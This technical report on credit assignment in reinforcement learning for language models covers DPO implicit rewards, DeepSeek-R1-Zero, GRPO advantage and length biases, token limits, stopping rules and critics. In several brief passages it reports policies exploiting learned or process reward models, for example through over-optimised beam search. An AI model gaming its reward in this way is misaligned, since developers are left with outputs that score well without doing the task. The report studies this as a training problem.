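The same result implies that comparisons of whole responses can't distinguish two token rewards that differ only by shaping, because both predict identical choices. A token's implicit reward is the change in expected outcome that the policy assigns to it, so a token with a low implicit reward may not be what the annotators objected to.

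### Credit assignment, beam search and falling rewards

Rafailov and colleagues tested three consequences of this theory on the Reddit summaries, with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters.

The first was credit assignment, which means working out which tokens made a completion better or worse. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The two false statements stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. Two further examples, with a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone", gave the same result. They describe the evidence as qualitative and give no error rate over a larger set, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often.

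The second concerned search. In theory, the continuation with the highest reward plus future value is also the one to which the optimal policy gives the highest probability. Beam search looks approximately for the most probable continuation by keeping several of the most likely partial responses at each step. On 256 held-out posts with GPT-4 as judge, five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over a single beam. Beyond five, responses grew much longer and win rates fell. One summary produced with 20 beams went on to copy out the post. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation of the learned reward. A PPO-trained model of 6 billion parameters showed the same pattern with fewer beams, improving at two and declining after that. The gain fits the theory, but the experiment did not directly compare beam search with a search that used a separately trained value function.

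The third consequence explains an oddity that practitioners had noticed: during DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls. The loss permits this, because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. The theory goes further and predicts a fall on average, since

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) \le 0.$$

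The average log-ratio over samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ starts at zero and must fall once the policy changes. If a policy shifts two equally likely tokens to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, one log-ratio rises by 0.47 and the other falls by 0.92, for an average of −0.22. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, which makes those responses resemble its samples, so their implicit rewards should fall too. In the plotted runs, these rewards fell while the gap between them and the rewards of rejected responses widened. Without the initial fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred responses showed little trend on average and stayed above zero.

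Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, worked on the same problem at the same time but derived a different loss. They evaluate each token by assuming that the reference policy continues after it, whereas $Q^*$ assumes that the optimal policy does. The values then no longer cancel completely, and the loss gains a term for the difference in token-by-token KL divergence between the two responses. In the two-token example, their formula for the optimal policy would give "ab" a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.76, so it does not maximise the response-level objective. Their loss is meant to control divergence more tightly. Using ordinary DPO on film reviews, they found that divergence grew faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones, and they report that the extra term gives a better balance between alignment and diversity.

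In 2025 Brown and colleagues used the correspondence between policies and action values to train a model on fresh samples. Their method writes the action value as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a learned state value and fits it to observed returns by least squares, so improving the value estimate also updates the policy. With 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, it matched PPO on the penalised objective with the same compute per update, and its responses won more often when a language model was used as the judge. The experiment supports the token-level theory as a basis for training algorithms, but it doesn't test whether DPO assigns credit to the right tokens.

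## A reasoning trace scored by an answer checker

When a question has a known answer, a program can check the policy's response against it, so training doesn't need a reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

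Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The developers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would narrow what the policy tried. The prompt asked for a reasoning process and then an answer, each in its own pair of tags. A trajectory is therefore a chain of thought (text that works towards the answer) followed by the answer. The state, action and transition are the same as for any other text. The horizon was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 tokens after that.

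The reward was the sum of an accuracy term and a format term, weighted equally. A rule-based checker computed the accuracy term. For mathematics, the policy had to put its answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and the checker returned 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code on test cases. The format term rewarded the policy for putting its reasoning inside the tags. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in long training runs.

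Over 10,400 steps, single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew steadily longer, with reasoning that ran from hundreds to thousands of tokens. They increasingly included checks and second attempts. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when the token limit doubled.

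The decision process has changed little since then. In *Bellman Policy Optimization*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) still use a terminal reward from a verifier. They sample 16 responses per prompt, as DeepSeek did, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a binary reward for an exact match with the correct answer and describes this as common practice. Most of the variation is in the update rule, which can affect accuracy. When Song and colleagues changed only the policy loss, and not the model, data or sampling, their method reached a peak average of 50.5% on AIME 2024 to 2026, 11 percentage points above a variant of the algorithm that DeepSeek used.

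### Actions with no reward of their own

The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, whereas a preference model takes the whole response as input, so any sentence can affect its score. Reasoning tokens are actions that change the state, and therefore the chance of a correct answer, but they receive no reward themselves. Two traces with the same answer get the same accuracy reward, even if one contains two errors that happen to cancel.

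The same applies to guesses. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. When a guess is right, the update makes every token of the trace more likely, just as it would for a sound derivation. Sound reasoning still gains more on average because it leads to the right answer more often, but a single sample is a noisy signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Giving different tokens in a trace different credit requires estimating progress partway through.

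DeepSeek's developers doubted that a critic could provide such an estimate. Later steps in a long trace may revise or contradict earlier ones, so it is hard to predict the final reward from the beginning. In their comparison on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than the critic-free alternative at the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, but nearly as well at $\lambda = 1$, where the advantage estimate uses the actual final score. Ahmadian and colleagues had found an effect in the same direction for short completions.

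Some developers use rewards that depend on the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one trace, so DeepSeek trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort responses by reasoning strategy, and scores a set of responses by multiplying its average accuracy by its diversity. An incorrect response can then receive a positive advantage because it uses a new strategy. By contrast, OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show the chain of thought to automated graders.

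### The group advantage

DeepSeek-R1-Zero used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between responses to the same prompt. The policy samples $G$ responses, the checker scores them, and each response gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in the response carries this same advantage. If the sampled responses come from the current policy, the update without the KL penalty is the policy gradient with $A_i$ as the weight:

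$$\frac1G \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, using each response once. Only the first batch was exactly on-policy, since the policy had already changed by the second. GRPO corrects for this with importance ratios and clipping, which matter more as responses get longer.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction $p$ of the group that is correct. A correct response has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

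| Correct out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A group in which all responses are right or all are wrong gives the policy no learning signal. Groups that are all wrong are common on hard questions. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of groups. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced several changes to GRPO, including dynamic sampling, which keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

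Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. Subtracting only the mean gives the gradient of the success probability $p$ for that question, up to a constant factor. In a large group, the division multiplies this gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2.0 for a question that the policy solves half the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. In effect, training maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over questions instead of the average of $p$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says it gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the rarer outcome in each group, but the average size of the advantage is 0.48 when one response in 16 is correct and 1.00 when eight are, so the division narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups without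 reversing it.

### Dividing by the length of the response

Many training programs compute the loss token by token and average it over each response before averaging over the group. This divides each advantage by the length of its response. The formula that DeepSeek published for R1-Zero treats each response as a whole and doesn't divide by length, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* analyses the version that does. The paper also reports the same division in popular open-source implementations of PPO, some of which predate GRPO.

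Suppose the policy writes four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 and lengths of 200, 1,000, 200 and 1,000 tokens. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The table shows the weight on each token, without the factor $1/G$.

| Reward | Tokens | Advantage | Divided by own length | DAPO | Dr. GRPO, constant of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
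| 1 | 200 | +1 | +0.005 | +0.00167 | +0.00025 |
| 1 | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.00167 | +0.00025 |
| 0 | 200 | −1 | −0.005 | −0.00167 | −0.00025 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.00167 | −0.00025 |

Because all the tokens in a response share one weight, the fourth column is the same as a response-level update with scores of +0.005, +0.001, −0.005 and −0.001. The long correct response gets a smaller reward than the short correct one, and the long wrong response gets a smaller penalty than the short wrong one. The policy therefore has an incentive to produce short responses when it is right and long ones when it is wrong. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) and the Arizona State study *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also describe this effect. On questions that the policy usually gets wrong, the incentive toward length applies to most responses.

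*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removes both biases with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, such as the token limit, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A higher learning rate makes up for the small numbers in the last column.

DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, 2,400 in the example, so every token in the group has the same weight. Length still affects the weights between questions. A group with ten times as many tokens gives each response a tenth of the weight, so questions that need long reasoning count for less. Each response's own length is also part of the total, so a little of the original bias remains in small groups.

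It is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth in length came from this bias. DeepSeek attributed the growth to the policy learning to use more thinking time, while *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the bias may also have contributed. Both could be true, and the bias alone would not explain why accuracy also rose. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* compared training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones, then repeated the experiment with the unbiased version of GRPO. The performance trends stayed the same, so the bias did not cause that study's main result.

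The KL penalty can instead favor shorter responses. When PPO penalizes each token for its divergence from the reference policy, the penalties add up over a longer response, and DeepSeek's developers warned that this may keep responses from growing. With an average divergence of 0.01 per token and $\beta = 0.05$, a trace of 10,000 tokens would receive a total penalty of 5, compared with a reward of 1. DeepSeek put the penalty in the loss instead of the reward, set its coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

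### What the token limit does to the reward

In the preference case, giving an unfinished response a score of zero was arbitrary. With an answer checker, zero means failure, and a trace that stops before its answer has failed to answer. If the checker returns zero in that case, the objective is

$$J_H(\theta) = P(\text{the policy gives a correct answer within } H \text{ tokens}).$$

This makes the limit part of the task. A sound but unfinished derivation of 32,000 tokens has little value under a limit of 32,768, because only 768 tokens remain. Under a limit of 65,536, the same text may have a high chance of success. DeepSeek therefore changed the values of such states when it doubled the limit. Some of the jump in accuracy may have come from traces that the old limit would have cut off.

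A zero reward also doesn't indicate why the trace failed. All the tokens of the unfinished trace become less likely, including good reasoning that needed a few more tokens to finish. Developers have therefore tried overlong penalties, which give these traces a negative reward that often grows gradually as the response approaches the limit, and overlong filtering, which leaves them out of the update.

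Consider a group with one correct answer, one wrong answer and two unfinished traces. GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

| Treatment of unfinished traces | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Each unfinished trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Left out | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |

The penalty encourages the policy to finish, but here it also gives the wrong answer a positive advantage, because its reward is above the group average. Training would make that wrong answer more likely. This is tolerable if correct answers soon become common, but on a question the policy can't solve, the penalty rewards the policy for ending its reasoning and writing any answer.

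Filtering an unfinished trace out of the update has the same effect as giving it the average reward of the finished ones. If the policy is right in 20% of its finished responses, an unfinished trace counts as 0.2, which is more than a wrong answer gets. Training then does less to encourage the policy to stop when it is unlikely to find the right answer. Filtering makes sense if the developer chose the limit to save memory and expects to raise it later. A zero reward is more suitable if the limit will also apply when people use the model.

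*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, describes DAPO as including a form of overlong reward shaping. It adopted DAPO's dynamic sampling, token weighting and removal of the KL penalty, but does not list overlong shaping among the features it adopted. *RPO* (2026) tested length-dependent rewards under a tight limit of 4,096 tokens, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and three runs of each experiment. Its method, which trains on parts of reasoning traces, reached higher accuracy than GRPO and DAPO when the reward accounted for length within the group. Without that term, accuracy sometimes fell, so the result supports length-aware rewards for this method and this limit.

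### Discounting as a random token budget

Discounting reduces the reward for a correct answer of $T$ tokens to $\gamma^{T-1}$, with no sudden cutoff. If an interruption ended the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after each token, the chance of reaching token $T$ would also be $\gamma^{T-1}$. Discounting is therefore equivalent to a random token budget with an average of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,000 tokens at $\gamma = 0.999$.

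Another rule gives a reward of 1 for every token from the solution through the limit. The return is then $H - T + 1$ for a solution within the limit and 0 otherwise. Dividing this return by $H$ gives the probability that a budget drawn uniformly from 1 to $H$ would have been enough. The table compares the three rules for $H = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.999$.

| Correct answer at token | Fixed limit | Discounting | $(H - T + 1)/H$ |
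|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 800 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

All three rules give wrong answers zero at any length, so none of them encourages the policy to make wrong answers longer. Discounting the reward differs in this way from dividing the advantage by length, which does encourage longer wrong answers. In the earlier group of four responses, discounting at $\gamma = 0.999$ before computing the advantages gives +1.55 for the short correct answer, +0.21 for the long correct answer and −0.88 for both wrong ones. The long correct answer's advantage is small because this discount is strong for traces of 1,000 tokens. For traces as long as R1-Zero's, $\gamma$ would have to be much closer to 1.

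### How large the budget should be

A developer still has to choose $H$. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, propose measuring the limit against the difficulty of the problem. If $T$ is the number of tokens the starting policy needs to reach its first correct solution, the relative budget is

$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb E[T]}.$$

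For a problem that takes the policy 800 tokens on average, a limit of 1,200 tokens gives $\xi = 1.5$. The theory uses the return $H - T + 1$ from the table above, which is higher the earlier the solution comes.

Its main result concerns how close training gets to the best policy within a given distance of the starting policy. With high probability, the remaining gap after $n$ sampled traces is at most proportional to

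$$\frac{H}{c_0(\xi)\, n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. The coefficient $c_0$ is the chance that a trace from the starting policy scores well above that policy's average. If such traces are rare, training has few good examples to learn from and needs many more samples. Wachi and colleagues then apply the result to repeated rounds of sampling and training. In the table, $\kappa$ is the squared size of the step that each round may take, and $f(\xi)$ describes how rarely the policy solves a problem in a small fraction $\xi$ of its average time. The entries leave out constants and logarithms.

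| Regime | $c_0$ | Improvement per round | Traces needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient, $\xi \ll 1$ | $f(\xi)$, close to 0 | at most $H\sqrt{\kappa f(\xi)}$ | $f(\xi)^{-3/2}/\sqrt\kappa$ |
| Balanced, $\xi$ around 1 | constant | at most $H\sqrt\kappa$ | $1/\sqrt\kappa$ |
| Ample, $\xi \gg 1$ | constant | at most $H\sqrt\kappa/\xi$ | $\xi/\sqrt\kappa$ |

Almost every trace scores zero if the budget is too small. If the budget is very large, almost every trace solves the problem early and scores close to $H$, so the traces differ too little to learn much from. If solution times follow a gamma distribution, the relative budget grows linearly over the rounds as the policy gets faster, and the number of traces needed per round grows with the square of the relative budget.

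The experiments had two parts. The first measured the learning signal without training, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH-500. For a Llama model on GSM8K, both $c_0$ and the variance of the reward were negligible below $\xi = 0.8$. The coefficient $c_0$ peaked around $\xi = 1.2$, and the variance levelled off between 1.5 and 1.8. The other models and datasets showed the same regimes.

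In the second part, Wachi and colleagues trained two of the models with GRPO for a fixed number of steps at different token limits. Accuracy was negligible for very small budgets, rose sharply as $\xi$ approached 1 and improved little beyond about 1.5. They recommend a relative budget between 1.5 and 2. Some of the sharp rise is less surprising than it seems from the theory, because a policy trained under a very short limit has hardly any finished answers to learn from.

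The assumptions limit how far the recommendation applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The theory requires $\mathbb E[T]$ to be finite, but $\mathbb E[T]$ is infinite if the policy has any chance of ending with a wrong answer and $T$ counts as infinite in that case. The theory's policy also becomes faster because its reward favors speed. R1-Zero's responses became longer under a reward that did not.

Wachi and colleagues leave the case of a single terminal reward of 1 or 0 as an open problem. The variance of this reward gives part of the answer. If the policy succeeds within the limit with probability $q$, the variance is $q(1-q)$, which is greatest at $q = 0.5$, when the limit equals the median solution time. For exponentially distributed times, this occurs at $\xi = 0.69$, well below the recommended range. This agrees with earlier work they cite, which found training most effective on problems with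 a success rate of 0.5. Variance is only one part of learning efficiency, but it shows that the best relative budget depends on the reward.

### Stopping early as an action

The token limit stops a trace no matter how far the reasoning has progressed. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, instead add to the vocabulary an action that ends the episode without an answer. This action earns a fixed reward $r_\bot$ between 0 and 1, representing the usefulness of the fallback, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model. A correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong answer 0.

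Without a KL penalty, the value of a partial trace is the probability that it will end in a correct answer. Their rule is to stop as soon as

$$V^\pi(x, y_{<t}) < r_\bot.$$

If the policy declines a fraction $\alpha$ of questions and answers the rest with accuracy $S$, the objective is $\alpha r_\bot + (1-\alpha) S$. A higher $r_\bot$ makes the policy stop more often and use fewer tokens.

In the two-token example from the start of the report, only "ab" is correct and the policy writes "a" first with probability 0.6. The value is 0.3 at the prompt, 0.5 after "a" and 0 after "b". With $r_\bot = 0.2$, the rule stops only when the first token is "b", which raises the expected reward from 0.30 to $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. Davidov and colleagues prove that, when the values are exact, the rule never does worse than always answering.

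The rule can still stop too soon. With $r_\bot = 0.4$, the value at the prompt is already below the threshold, so the rule declines immediately and earns 0.4. Waiting for one token and stopping only after "b" would earn $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.46$. The rule misses this because $V^\pi$ is computed as if the policy always continues to the end, which leaves out the option of stopping later. The paper's comparison with stopping at a fixed position includes a correction for this loss, which is 0.06 here. The loss disappears if traces with low values cannot recover. The paper also proves that the rule is optimal when there is no KL penalty and the underlying policy is already the best one that always answers, which the policy in this example is not.

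The experiments used Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 models with about 7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. A small network estimated the value from the model's internal activations. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 answered 16% correctly without the option to stop. When it declined 90% of the questions, it answered 64% of the rest correctly, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best baseline. Deciding from the prompt alone saves more tokens, because the model generates none for a declined question. Stopping partway saved 92 to 95% as many tokens as deciding from the prompt when the model declined 90% of questions, but only 63 to 86% as many when it declined 10%.

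## Estimating progress partway through a reasoning trace

The stopping rule at the end of the last section depends on the value of an unfinished trace. That value can also show which steps of the trace helped. An answer checker scores only finished responses, so a training program has to estimate the value at every earlier point.

### Credit as a change in the chance of success

With a terminal reward $R$ of 1 or 0 and no discount, the value of a prefix (the prompt and the trace so far) is the probability that the policy finishes correctly from there. The advantage from the start of the report, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, is then the change in this probability. The changes along a trace sum to $R - V(s_0)$. This holds whether an action is one token or a longer step, such as a line of algebra.

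Suppose the policy has a 0.3 chance of solving a problem. After each of the first three steps the chance is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the fourth step completes the correct answer, which makes it 1. Each step's credit is the change in this chance, so the credits are +0.2, −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1. They sum to 0.7, the final reward minus the starting value. A response-level update with a baseline of 0.3 would weight all four steps by 0.7, including the second, which lowered the chance of success. If the fourth step had produced a wrong answer, its credit would be −0.9 and the other three credits would stay the same, but the response-level weight would be −0.3 for every step.

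These values depend on the policy. A mistake that the policy reliably corrects barely lowers the value, but a sound approach that the policy can't complete does lower it. A step's credit therefore measures how much it helped this policy, not whether it was correct.

Song and colleagues used the sum to avoid estimating intermediate values. Their theoretical objective requires only the final reward and the value of the prompt, and they prove that it has the same optimum as an objective with a separate advantage for every token. In practice, they train with an approximate loss that gives each response a single group advantage. Its accuracy gain of 3.1 percentage points over the strongest of four alternatives is therefore weak evidence about the benefit of estimating progress within a trace.

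### Fresh rollouts from a prefix

The most direct way to estimate the value $V$ partway through a trace is to sample $n$ continuations from that point with the current policy and take the fraction that end correctly. This estimate is right on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/n}$. At a value of 0.5, 16 continuations give a standard error of 0.125. A credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.18, nearly as large as the first step's credit in the example. Reducing the standard error of each value to 0.05 would take 100 continuations per value.

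Estimating value by sampling continuations takes many more tokens as traces get longer. For a 10,000-token trace, sampling 16 continuations from each of nine evenly spaced points takes about 720,000 more tokens, assuming the continuations end at about the same place as the trace. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives this extra computation as the drawback of VinePPO and SPO, two methods that estimate values this way.

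*ProbePO* (2026) limits computation by estimating progress only at selected boundaries between reasoning steps. It uses the differences between successive estimates to adjust each segment's credit. It keeps the response's average token advantage at its GRPO value, so a noisy estimate can move credit to the wrong segment without changing the average.

### A trained critic and generalised advantage estimation

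A critic $V_\phi$ is usually trained by least squares to predict the final rewards of sampled traces. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the mean reward given the prefix. Each reward is 0 or 1, so this mean is the probability of success given the prefix, which is how *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes the critic's target. Once trained, the critic can estimate the value at every token without additional rollouts, but it requires memory and computation for a second model, often as large as the policy. Unlike rollouts, a critic can also have the same error on all similar prefixes, and sampling more traces for the policy update doesn't average that error out.

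Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) controls how much the policy update relies on the critic. Let $\delta_t = V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$ be the predicted change from one action, with the actual reward in place of the value after the last action. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate includes only the immediate change. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. The table shows the example with three values of $\lambda$, assuming the critic is exactly right and each step is one action.

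| Step | Chance of success | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.63 | +0.70 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.2 | −0.30 | +0.46 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.9 | +0.70 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 4 | 0.9 to 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the harmful second step has a positive weight because this trace happened to recover. Only 20% of traces recover from that prefix. The step gets a weight of +0.5 in those traces and −0.5 in the other 80%, for an average of −0.3. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives −0.3 without the noise, provided the critic is right.

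Suppose the critic puts the chance after the second step at 0.5 instead of 0.2. At $\lambda = 0$ the credits become +0.2, 0, +0.4 and +0.1. The second step no longer appears harmful, and the credits still sum to 0.7, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the error. At $\lambda = 1$ the same error changes only the weight of the third step, from 0.8 to 0.5. The error shifts that weight by the same amount for every continuation from that prefix, so it adds noise but no bias.

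In the table, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives results close to those for $\lambda = 1$ because the trace has only four actions. When each token is an action, the weight of a later change at $\lambda = 0.95$ halves about every 14 tokens and falls to 0.6% after 100. The estimates for early tokens in a long trace then depend almost entirely on the critic. This fits DeepSeek's finding that PPO did much better on mathematics at $\lambda = 1$ than at 0.95.

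Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, instead adapt the setting to the length $L$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The final change then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage, whatever the length. With the chosen value of $\alpha = 0.4$, the weight is about 8%.

### How accurate the estimates are

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for value estimates. They cut reasoning traces at random points, sampled 20 new continuations from each point, and used their success rate as the reference value. One test froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and trained a standard PPO critic on its responses to about 1,000 mathematics problems. On held-out data, the critic's average error at $\lambda = 1$ was 0.161. The average reward for a group of responses to the same problem, which is constant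 throughout a trace, had an error of 0.164. The critic's predictions clustered around that average, so it had learned roughly how hard each problem was but little about progress within a trace.

Chen and colleagues propose two estimates that take less compute by reusing the responses already sampled for a prompt. Numca groups partial responses that contain the same numbers and averages their final rewards. Hista uses the policy's internal activations to find the most similar partial responses and averages their final rewards, giving closer matches more weight. The table gives each method's average error for a 3-billion-parameter policy.

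| Estimate | Number-heavy mathematics | Other mathematics | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 40 responses | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, tested on its training data | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One fresh rollout | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
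| Two fresh rollouts | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three fresh rollouts | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Hista's estimates are about as accurate as those from two fresh rollouts at every prefix. Some of the error in every row comes from the reference, which is a noisy estimate based on 20 continuations. When the true value is 0.5, even a perfect estimate would differ from the reference by 0.09 on average.

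Better estimates improved training modestly. Adding Hista to DAPO raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the randomness of training. Accuracy also fell slightly when they combined Hista with GSPO, an algorithm that optimises whole responses.

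### Repairing the critic

Chen and colleagues tested a standard critic, and other work suggests that the standard way of training critics is part of the problem. *S3AC* (2026) identifies two obstacles early in training. The initial policy produces few long, correct responses to learn from, and the critic's newly added output layer can dominate the gradients.

To look for failures, Qi and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so the reward should have approached 100%. Training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ after they replaced PPO's clipping rule, but it became unstable again at $\lambda = 0.99$. The critic was meant to estimate the probability of success, but it was predicting values outside the range from 0 to 1, and bounding its output restored stability.

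They also changed the critic's training target. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the usual target includes the critic's own earlier predictions. The critic soon fitted this target almost perfectly, but policy training remained unstable, so the close fit did not show that the critic's predictions were accurate. Using the actual final reward as the target made training faster and more stable.

On a larger set of 40,300 problems, the full method sampled one response per prompt and outperformed a group-based baseline that sampled 16. Both used the same total number of responses, so the critic allowed each update to cover more problems.

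Other methods change a critic's output or input. The critic in *TPPO* (2026) outputs a change in log-odds at each position, adds up the changes and converts the total to a probability. In the example, the first three changes would be +0.85, −1.39 and +3.58. This design builds gradual changes in value into the network, whereas an ordinary critic predicts each value separately. The critic in *Privy to the Foil* (2026) can use other responses to the same prompt as references, and the paper reports better value estimates and policies with two base models.

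Because developers discard the critic after training, they can also give it the reference answer. Adding the answer doesn't change the correct value, because the prompt already determines the answer, but it can make the value easier to learn. In Qi and colleagues' small test, the reference answer made the critic more accurate and training faster, but performance on new problems began to decline earlier.

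### Updating before the answer is complete

Most of these methods still need a finished response for every update. Wen and colleagues use $\lambda = 0$ for some problems, so the policy can learn from an unfinished response. They cut an earlier trace at a random point and sample 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens. The critic, the policy model with a different prompt, rates each resulting prefix from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each continuation's advantage is its rating minus the group's average rating.

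The method relies on the critic for a problem only if the critic's recent errors are small, both overall and on that problem, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. Otherwise, it runs the continuations to the end and gives them real scores. It also runs full continuations for a quarter of the problems where it relies on the critic, so that the critic's errors can still be measured.

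They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others, with a language model grading the proofs. GRPO peaked at 18.50%. The critic-based method passed that score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and peaked at 20.57%. A version of GRPO that also restarted from earlier prefixes performed much worse for the same computation, so restarting alone doesn't explain the gain.

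When the method relied on the critic for every problem, without the per-problem check, the score fell from 13.56% to 13.10% between steps 30 and 40, while a comparable run with the check reached 15.33%. When the continuations were shortened to 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.62% and then declined. Large pieces of progress are apparently easier for a critic to judge than small ones, which limits how finely this method can assign credit.

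The critic was still far from exact. On 256 partial proofs, its direct prediction had an average error of 0.211, compared with 0.065 for the average over 16 continuations, some of which had real scores. Advantages based on the critic had a correlation of only 0.39 with those from full continuations, although those from full continuations are noisy too. The per-problem check also requires repeated passes over the same problems, so the method doesn't yet suit training that uses each problem once.

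### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model scores the steps of a trace. To train it, developers need labels, either from people who judge each step or from rollouts that estimate each step's value. They then have to run it as an additional model while training the policy. Its scores may be wrong, and the policy can learn to exploit the errors. A model trained to recognise correct steps also has a different target from a critic, since a correct step may not make a correct final answer more likely.

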